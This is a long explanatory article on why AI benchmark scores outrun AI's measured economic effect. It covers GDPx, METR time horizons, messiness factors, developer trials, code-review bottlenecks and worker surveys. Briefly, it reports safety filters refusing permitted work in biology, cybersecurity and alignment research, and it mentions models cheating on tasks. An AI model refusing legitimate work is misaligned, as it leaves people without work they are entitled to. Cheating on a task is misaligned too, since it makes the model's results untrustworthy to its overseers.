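SWE-bench has nearly the opposite gap. It consists of code that a set of tests can check, so it can include the shipping calculation but can't measure whether customers will find the checkout page pleasant to use. Every form of grading favours some kinds of work. Tests favour code, human evaluators with a browser favour pictures and sound, and APEX-Agents' AI judge favours answers that it can break down into separate facts. In an earlier article, Epoch AI compared this preference for easily graded work to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there, even if they were lost somewhere else.

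The kinds of work a test favours can make AI look more or less capable than it is. Programming tasks probably overstate its ability across the economy, because developers can easily train models on such tasks. The Remote Labor Index may have understated it. Brand and Burnham thought its low scores early in 2026 were partly due to AI models' general weakness with images and other media, as well as to the length of the projects. A 4% score on visual and audio work was a poor estimate of what AI could do with a spreadsheet.

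A benchmark could correct some of these biases by weighting each type of task by its share of the work being measured. Suppose programming makes up 60% of a benchmark but 8% of that work, and AI passes 80% of the programming tasks and 30% of the rest. The plain average is 60%, while the weighted average is 34%. But weighting can't supply a score for work that the benchmark omits, and it gives unreliable results where only a handful of tasks represent a whole profession.

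### Testing where AI is worth the most

Matching the economy may be the wrong aim for some purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm and newsletter that covers AI and its hardware. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that AI's effect is very uneven across the economy and will become more so. Many tasks are already too simple to justify paying for a model like Fable 5.2. The researchers conclude that anyone tracking the best models should test them in the fields where those models will have the most impact.

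The cookware shop's product descriptions fit this argument, because a cheap model can already write that a pan is 28 centimetres wide and suitable for an oven, and a better model would add almost nothing. But a company that designs computer chips might pay a hundred times as much for a model that catches one more error before production. If a benchmark gives the two kinds of work equal weight, half of its score will stop moving just as improvements in the other half become valuable.

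Kan and colleagues therefore criticise two other broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam (where GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%), for choosing their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations. SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data suppliers, come from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research.

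GDPx was much harder for the models than most new benchmarks. When it appeared on 1 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. These low scores leave room to measure future progress, as Kan and colleagues wanted. But tasks that separate the best models from one another don't necessarily resemble a specialist's ordinary week, so the scores don't show that AI fails at four-fifths of the valuable work in these fields.

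Some of the failures are refusals, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these three fields, and think either ranking is defensible. For a biologist, a refusal leaves the work undone, even if the model could have done it without the filter.

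The second ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance, where GDPx normally requires a task to be entirely right. Under the strict rule, two models that finish no tasks both score zero, even if one gets much closer. Partial credit shows that difference, so somebody comparing models may prefer it, but a law firm deciding whether to hand a contract to a model would want the strict score.

GDPx is most useful to a company deciding which frontier model to build or buy. A government that wants to know how many office workers AI might affect would learn more from a benchmark whose tasks reflect how many people work in each job, including the dull tasks that a cheap model can do. Even a small saving on each of those tasks could matter more to the economy than a large advance in quantitative trading, because so many more people do them.

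Choosing fields by value also requires knowing in advance where AI will be valuable, which a benchmark might help to find out. SemiAnalysis's list includes law, one of the fields that Wang and colleagues consider neglected, but omits management, which they single out as a valuable, highly digital field that benchmarks neglect. An AI system that made a company's managers slightly better at choosing projects could be worth a great deal, but a grader might have to wait a year to find out whether their choices had improved.

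## Whether these differences predict where AI fails

The cookware shop's owner may want to know which of next month's jobs to give to an agent. The four properties help only if they predict where agents fail. Most of the experiments so far removed a property from a task and recorded how far the score fell, which shows that the property can matter. But the owner is asking whether, if two jobs would each take the developer a day, an agent will do worse at the one with the vaguer goal or the one whose result is harder to check.

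To test whether these differences predict where AI fails, researchers have to compare jobs of the same length, because agents do worse at longer jobs anyway. METR's time horizon gives them a way to do this.

### Length as a yardstick

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025 with 170 tasks. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and one of the longer ones is making a program that tests financial trades run much faster, which takes eight hours. People spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks, and each task's length is the typical time they took when they succeeded.

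Each model then gets its own curve. For a model with horizon h, the odds of success on a task that takes people time t are (h/t)^β, where β controls how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. Task length was a good predictor, explaining roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

The horizons from 2025 are out of date. The best model at the time, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

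METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

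The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

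The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Something other than length must make many of the 2-minute tasks hard.

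### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR first tried to find out what else matters by listing 16 "messiness" factors. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in each of the longer tasks, giving each of those tasks a score from 0 to 16.

Several factors correspond to the properties of contest tasks. One applies if the task hides part of its scoring in a way that makes the best course of action unclear. Another applies if the agent has to gather information it couldn't have known beforehand, and a third if the task gives it no way to check its answer. Others concern continuing work, such as an environment that changes on its own and mistakes that can't be undone. No factor covers whether a solution exists, which couldn't have varied because METR had confirmed that a person could complete every task.

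The tasks were fairly tidy. Their average messiness score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI did worse on messier tasks. For each additional messiness factor, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

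Choosing a shipping fee that covers the shop's costs and keeps its customers might score 9 for messiness. It is a real problem, the carrier's prices change, Christmas also affects sales, and the owner hasn't said how many lost customers would be too many. If METR's figure held here, an agent's success rate would be 47 percentage points lower than on a task of the same length and average messiness, so an 80% chance of success would become 33%. But this estimate extends a straight line past the messiest task METR had, so the true figure could be quite different.

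METR chose factors that seemed to give models trouble at the time, so the factors' relationship with those models' failures is less surprising than it looks. Kwa and colleagues expected the factors to be less predictive for much later models.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to guess the effect of a single change. The task was to find a fact in "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. In a messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names like "final", and the question no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the ARA report, and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

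### Twenty-five features and almost no pattern

In 2026, a researcher working with METR's data looked for task features that would predict the failures of newer models. The researcher put GPT-5.4 in the environment of each of the longer tasks, with the same tools an agent would have, and had it rate the task on about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can easily check its exact score, whether the task resembles those that developers train models on, and whether the agent can solve it by combining methods it has already learned.

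The researcher then calculated how far the success rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were above or below the rates predicted from each task's length. If easy checking helps, success rates should mostly be higher than predicted on tasks that are easy to check.

The study found almost no evidence that these differences predict where AI fails. The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the other features, only the use of known methods had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, on only one of three measures, and barely.

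One analysis found no clear support for a popular account of where AI agents are strongest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written that they do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. The analysis turned this description into a feature to test it.

The researcher still thinks that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and had several explanations for the missing pattern. The most important is that METR's tasks are too alike. They are all software tasks that a program can grade, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. It can hide a strong relationship, as in this invented example:

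| Job | Ease of checking, 0 to 10 | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agree new terms with a supplier | 1 | 20% |
| Redesign the checkout page | 3 | 30% |
| Write to the restaurants | 5 | 55% |
| Calculate shipping charges | 8 | 85% |
| Repair the stock report | 9 | 75% |
| Convert the price list to a new format | 10 | 85% |

Across all six jobs, success rises with ease of checking, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But a researcher who could study only jobs that a program can grade would have just the last three. Among those three, the correlation is zero, so the researcher might conclude that ease of checking makes no difference.

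Range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the messiness scores did predict success on largely the same tasks. Those scores had the advantages of being assigned by people and of adding up 16 factors, so small effects could accumulate. They also described the weaknesses of older models, which newer ones may have partly overcome.

The ratings of the 25 features may have been too rough. GPT-5.4 had to give yes-or-no answers about features that vary by degree, it couldn't see model solutions, and the researcher checked only some of its answers. The success rates contain errors too. A model that cheats on a task scores zero, even if it could have done the task honestly.

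Comparing tasks of equal length also removes some of the features' effect. If missing information makes a job take a person three hours instead of one, METR counts it as a three-hour task. An agent that does no worse on it than on other three-hour tasks will then appear unaffected by the missing information, although it would have done better with a complete brief. The study therefore shows at most that, within METR's set, the features add little to a prediction that already uses human time, and a clearer brief could still improve an agent's results.

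The researcher guesses that agents do best when they already know roughly which methods to use, or when they can improve a solution bit by bit while watching a score. The agents that reduced ten faults in small models worked in the second way.

### Tests outside METR's set

If range restriction hid the pattern, comparing benchmarks that differ more should reveal it. MirrorCode, in which an agent has to reproduce a program it can run but not read, is a promising case. Agents do better on it than their results on METR's main tasks would suggest. METR has suggested that this may be because the original program gives the agent an exact specification to check its work against, because AI companies already train their models on similar tasks, or both.

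These two reasons are hard to separate because companies can most easily train on tasks that come with a way to check the result. But they lead to different advice. If the exact specification itself helps, the shop's owner can get better work from today's agents by writing one. Writing one will help less with an unusual job if agents do well because they trained on similar tasks.

OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark in 2025 from about 1,400 freelance software jobs on Upwork that had paid more than $1 million in total. A co-author of the time-horizon study wrote in a post for METR that OpenAI had found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and that he still didn't know why. The result is puzzling because better-paid jobs presumably take longer, so models should fail at them more often.

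Price may be a poor guide to working time. A client might pay $1,000 for a quick repair because their shop is losing sales or because nobody else wanted the job. If price doesn't track working time, SWE-Lancer provides little evidence about whether long tasks are harder. If it does, length must predict success less well on commercial jobs than on METR's tasks. Either way, the client can't safely assume that an agent will succeed at the cheap jobs and fail at the expensive ones.

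Visual work shows that a task can have all four properties and still be hard for AI. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that time horizons in mathematics were about the same as in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on these tasks. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. A task such as setting a calendar reminder through the ordinary menus is clear, complete, easy to check and plainly possible, but a model will fail at it if it can't tell which button is which.

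The ratio is probably smaller now that an agent has completed 73% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. But it is still a reason not to treat the four properties as a complete list, because an agent that misreads the photographs can still fail when the brief has a clear goal and a good check.

### A constant discount or slower progress

If messy work is harder for AI, it matters a great deal whether the gap is growing. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak was sure that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, but unsure whether they also improve more slowly there. The tax could be a fixed multiplier, so that a model's horizon on messy work is always, say, one-eighth of its horizon on tests, or one hour when the test horizon is eight. Alternatively, the horizon could take longer to double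 on messy work.

The two possibilities look the same at first and then move far apart. Suppose horizons on test tasks double every four months:

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Messy work with a constant discount | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Messy work that doubles every eight months | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |

With a constant discount, messy work reaches eight hours one year after test tasks did, and the delay never gets longer. If messy work instead progresses more slowly, it takes two years to reach eight hours, and by then test tasks are 64 times ahead.

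Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the rate of progress then, models would reach a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. This would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon was half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time was twice as long. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs therefore depend much more on the rate of progress on messy work than on how much shorter the horizon is on such work today.

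METR's trends from 2023 to 2025 support the constant discount. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier and a tidier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates remained lower in the messier half, but their improvement showed no sign of slowing.

Equal gains in percentage points don't prove equal progress, though. On METR's curve, a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 6, while a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies them by 9. More importantly, even the messier half of the tasks was tidy compared with office work, and a program graded all of it. These results can't show how fast models improve at work that scores 12 out of 16 for messiness.

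There is limited evidence that reliability is another example of a constant discount. In 2025, horizons at an 80% success rate were much shorter than at 50%, but they doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207. METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, fitted to all of a model's results, so its 80% estimate isn't a separate measurement.

Evidence from less test-like work is mixed. The maintainers' study found only weak signs that the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code was growing. Scores on the Remote Labor Index barely moved for months and then rose to 41.3%. A delay would produce this pattern, since the freelance projects take professionals 29 hours on average and models would have had to become capable of long tasks before they could finish many of them. But the projects have complete briefs, so the rise is little evidence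 that models can handle vague ones.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The clearest recent acceleration is on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company, with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are improving on these tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

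The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is quite unsure of this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

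METR compared well-specified tasks with the same sort of tasks in an earlier period and gave no matching rate for badly specified ones, so its result doesn't prove that messy work is falling behind. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. The discount is constant if AI progress on messy work has sped up just as much, but if that progress has kept its old pace, messy work falls behind by a further year of normal progress every year.

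There is some reason to expect AI to fall behind on work that is hard to measure. AI agents are good at research when they have a score to improve, so they may speed up progress most on abilities that developers can already measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where training with automatic checks is easiest. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without external tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on, but Epoch AI also had too little older data to be sure of the result.

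Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that AI is progressing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

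The size of the gap fits either view. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Only the slow growth since June supports a difference in the rate of progress, and it covers just four months. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from index scores, so a conversion error could make the gap appear to grow. Employees may also have given the models harder or vaguer tasks as their trust grew, which would hold the internal horizon down even as the models improved.

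How researchers time people can also distort the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. One likely reason is that SWE-bench's time estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. When METR gave outsiders four tasks that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes older models look worse than they were, so progress looks too fast. If OpenAI and Google timed their own researchers, who know the code well, their internal horizons would be shorter than METR's even for the same work.

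METR has begun to test work that depends on judgement. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a large gap in November 2026 but can't show whether it is growing, because METR has no earlier scores on these tasks. Testing newer models on the same tasks over a few more rounds would show a trend, as long as METR's staff keep the same standard for a useful evaluation.

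## What happened to output where AI was put to work

Test scores can't show what changes when people use AI at work. Someone who uses a system well may benefit from it even if it fails many tasks alone, and a company may see little change after buying one that passes them. Several groups have therefore measured how AI changes output, cost or labour outside tests. Most studied software, the paid work most like a contest because a developer can run code and test it.

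### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result is now out of date, but newer trials have been hard to run. METR (2026) repeated the experiment in late 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

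Suppose a developer has seven 2-hour jobs that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour job that it cuts to 2 hours. AI saves 18 of the 34 hours. If the developer submits only the seven short jobs, the trial shows no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away more people.

Earlier trials had a more positive result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly selected developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks.

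### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

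The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had other causes, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, they would attribute a 25% gain to AI, because 30 is 25% more than 24.

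The main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Other methods give an average gain since adoption of between 14% and 42%. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the evidence that AI helped is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

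A study by He and colleagues found no sign that engineers were splitting pull requests to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and METR's maintainers had rejected some AI-written changes for being verbose.

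Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

Together, these figures imply that for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 a year later, and that the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

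The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were reading less of the code. Also, problems that make code hard to maintain may take years to appear.

Other projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed pull requests with visible AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive users may account for most of it.

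The age of the code may explain part of the disagreement between the trials. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories used more modern technology too, so age may not be the reason for the difference. METR's first trial also used mature projects, whose developers already knew the code well and had less to gain from help with it.

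### From lines of code to downloads

A merged pull request may still be far from anything a customer uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the later stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table gives the increase in each kind of output about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered, packaged version of the software.

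| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The two studies roughly agree where they measure the same thing. Pull requests doubled at He and colleagues' company and rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level in Demirer and colleagues' study. Demirer and colleagues' result looks more disappointing mainly because they also measured what happened after the code was written.

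Busy periods explain little of the increase. Developers might adopt a tool just as they start a big project, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and commits rose 23% after developers adopted a tool for packaging software. They rose 109% after developers adopted interactive AI agents.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on releases to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Demirer adds that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't good at.

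Releases may also have become bigger. If developers make 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases, the average release could contain nearly twice as many changes as before. A 30% increase in releases would then understate how much new software users received.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also more than doubled. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The researchers measured use by downloads, except in Apple's store, where they used the number of ratings.

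The share of new Apple apps that found almost no users, measured as fewer than ten ratings after three months, rose from about 79% to 86%. The number that found at least a small audience may still have grown, because 14% of 100,000 apps is more than 21% of 50,000.

Downloads tend to understate productivity gains because people have limited time for apps, so developers could make better apps without increasing downloads. App stores also leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves. If the cookware shop's developer used AI to fix the checkout, the work might add several pull requests and no downloads, even though it could save the shop €600 a month.

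### Hours saved and value gained

Another approach is to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, as Epoch AI did for the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each day one of 41 core contributors worked.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from only about two days out of 101, but the share was also about 1% or lower in the second half of 2025, so the rise is probably real. Each day's total is less certain, because on the typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

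Even if the estimates were perfect, these hours would overstate what the engineers gained, because without AI they would have built less, or something else, rather than spend 24 hours producing the same code.

METR (2026) explains the problem with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. Suppose AI makes pull requests five times as fast as they used to be, and that they used to take five hours instead of one. The engineer then used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day and now produces 4 of each. There are three ways to measure the gain:

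- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast at it.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is 3 times as fast at that.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen from about 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times.

The gain in value lies between the two gains in speed because the engineer now does more of the work that AI has made quick. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and somebody does it only because AI has made it quick. If the shop's developer builds an animated map of every parcel because it takes ten minutes, the weeks it would once have taken overstate what the shop gained.

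Workers' estimates show a similar difference. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found median reported gains of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. People may overestimate both. Developers in the early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

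### Support, law and product development

Customer support is easy to measure because every chat leaves a record. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Randomly chosen support workers got an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could use, change or ignore its suggestions.

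Access to the assistant shortened the time to identify a problem by 8.2%, or 3.2 seconds, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days didn't change. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules limited which solutions a worker could offer, so a faster diagnosis didn't make a refund more likely.

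Results varied widely between workers. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The best workers spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked.

In law, the benefits have been clearest on narrow tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor hasn't responded. In a randomised trial, the assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. *Minnesota Law Magazine's AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) draws on a study of law students to recommend AI for specific, well-defined tasks, especially when lawyers can judge the output themselves.

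But AI also helps with work that has no exact test. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, found that AI was particularly useful for complex tasks such as writing persuasive letters. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. A new product idea is harder to check than a computer program, so AI can be useful even when its output is hard to check.

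### Surveys and payrolls

Surveys cover more kinds of work than these experiments. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, run with the polling company Ipsos in July. Among people who do each task, 57% use AI to design software or computer systems, 46% to analyse data, 39% to read work documents and 25% to maintain records. AI does most or all of the task for 10% of those who design software, and for less than 7% of those who do any other task.

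Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of tasks where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. One in five workers said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to another person.

AI chatbots had not noticeably changed Danish pay by the end of 2024. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked official records of earnings and hours to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks. Workers who had adopted chatbots fared almost the same as similar workers who hadn't, and the study rules out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. It found no significant effect in any of the occupations. An earlier version, *Large Language Models,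 Small Labor Market Effects*, had reached the same conclusion.

Output may have changed even though pay did not. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, which can benefit an employer even if their pay stays the same. The records end before coding agents became widespread, so they don't cover the tools that doubled pull requests in 2026. Chatbot users moved to new occupations more often, which was an early sign of change. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to affect the average.

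Company revenue is just as hard to interpret. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions law firms whose revenue grew 13% while their billable hours hardly rose. Their lawyers may have done more per hour, or the firms may have raised their prices.

### Easier work or a head start

Most of these results fit the idea that AI helps more when work is well specified and easy to check. Software has the highest rate of AI use in Epoch AI's survey and some of the largest measured gains. Within software, gains are largest in writing code and smallest in publishing it, which requires more judgement.

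Record keeping doesn't fit the pattern, because workers use AI for it less than for any other task in the survey, even though a record usually has a clear format and a right answer. Alibaba's support workers also followed standard procedures, and they saved only a few seconds per chat. This may be partly because well-defined work is often quick already. If a clerk can enter an invoice in ten seconds, asking an AI system and checking the result could easily take longer.

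Programmers also had a head start, since GitHub released its autocomplete tool in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain was far larger after nine months of use than at the beginning. Comparing programmers who have used AI for years with lawyers who started last month would therefore make AI look better suited to programming, even if it suited both jobs equally.

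AI companies have also put a lot of effort into coding, partly because code is easy to check. If the same effort could produce equally good tools for lawyers, the present gap would be weak evidence of how far AI can go in law.

Software work is also unusually well recorded. An agent can read the code, its history and the discussions about it on the same computer, while much of what the cookware shop's staff know was never written down. These records also make software work easier to study than management, since GitHub counts every pull request and there is no similar count of good management decisions.

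The same work can be easier for one person to check than for another. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, whose data end in 2024, reports that only experienced developers became more productive with AI. This may be because they can often spot a bad suggestion at once. However, Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and He and colleagues found no clear difference between most levels of seniority.

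A fairer test would keep the job and the workers the same and change only how easy the AI's output is to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites an experiment that came close, in which 206 law students worked through legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. When it gave them a summary instead, they were neither faster nor better. Easier checking may explain the difference, because a reader can check a highlighted passage on the spot but has to search the complaint to check a summary. Highlighting also leaves less to read, since a summary adds text to the original.

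## How much the choice of tasks explains

AI's test scores have risen much faster than its measured effect on the economy, and task selection is one possible reason. Task selection is the filtering by which some kinds of task become contest problems or benchmark items and others don't. The argument has five steps:

1. Contests and most benchmarks select tasks that are well-specified, self-contained, verifiable and guaranteed to be solvable. This is well established, since benchmark makers discard unclear tasks, as OpenAI did when its screening removed 68.3% of a set of SWE-bench tasks.
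2. AI does worse on tasks that lack one of these properties. This is true of some properties, since GPT-5.6 Luna passed 75 of 100 freelance jobs with complete requirements but only 49 when it had to ask for them.
3. Most economically valuable work lacks at least one property. This is very plausible, but it rests mainly on examples, not on a count of jobs.
4. Test scores therefore overstate how much work AI can usefully take over. This holds for software at least, since maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.
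5. This overstatement accounts for much of the reason AI's economic effect has been limited. This is the least certain step, because several other causes could have limited the effect just as much.

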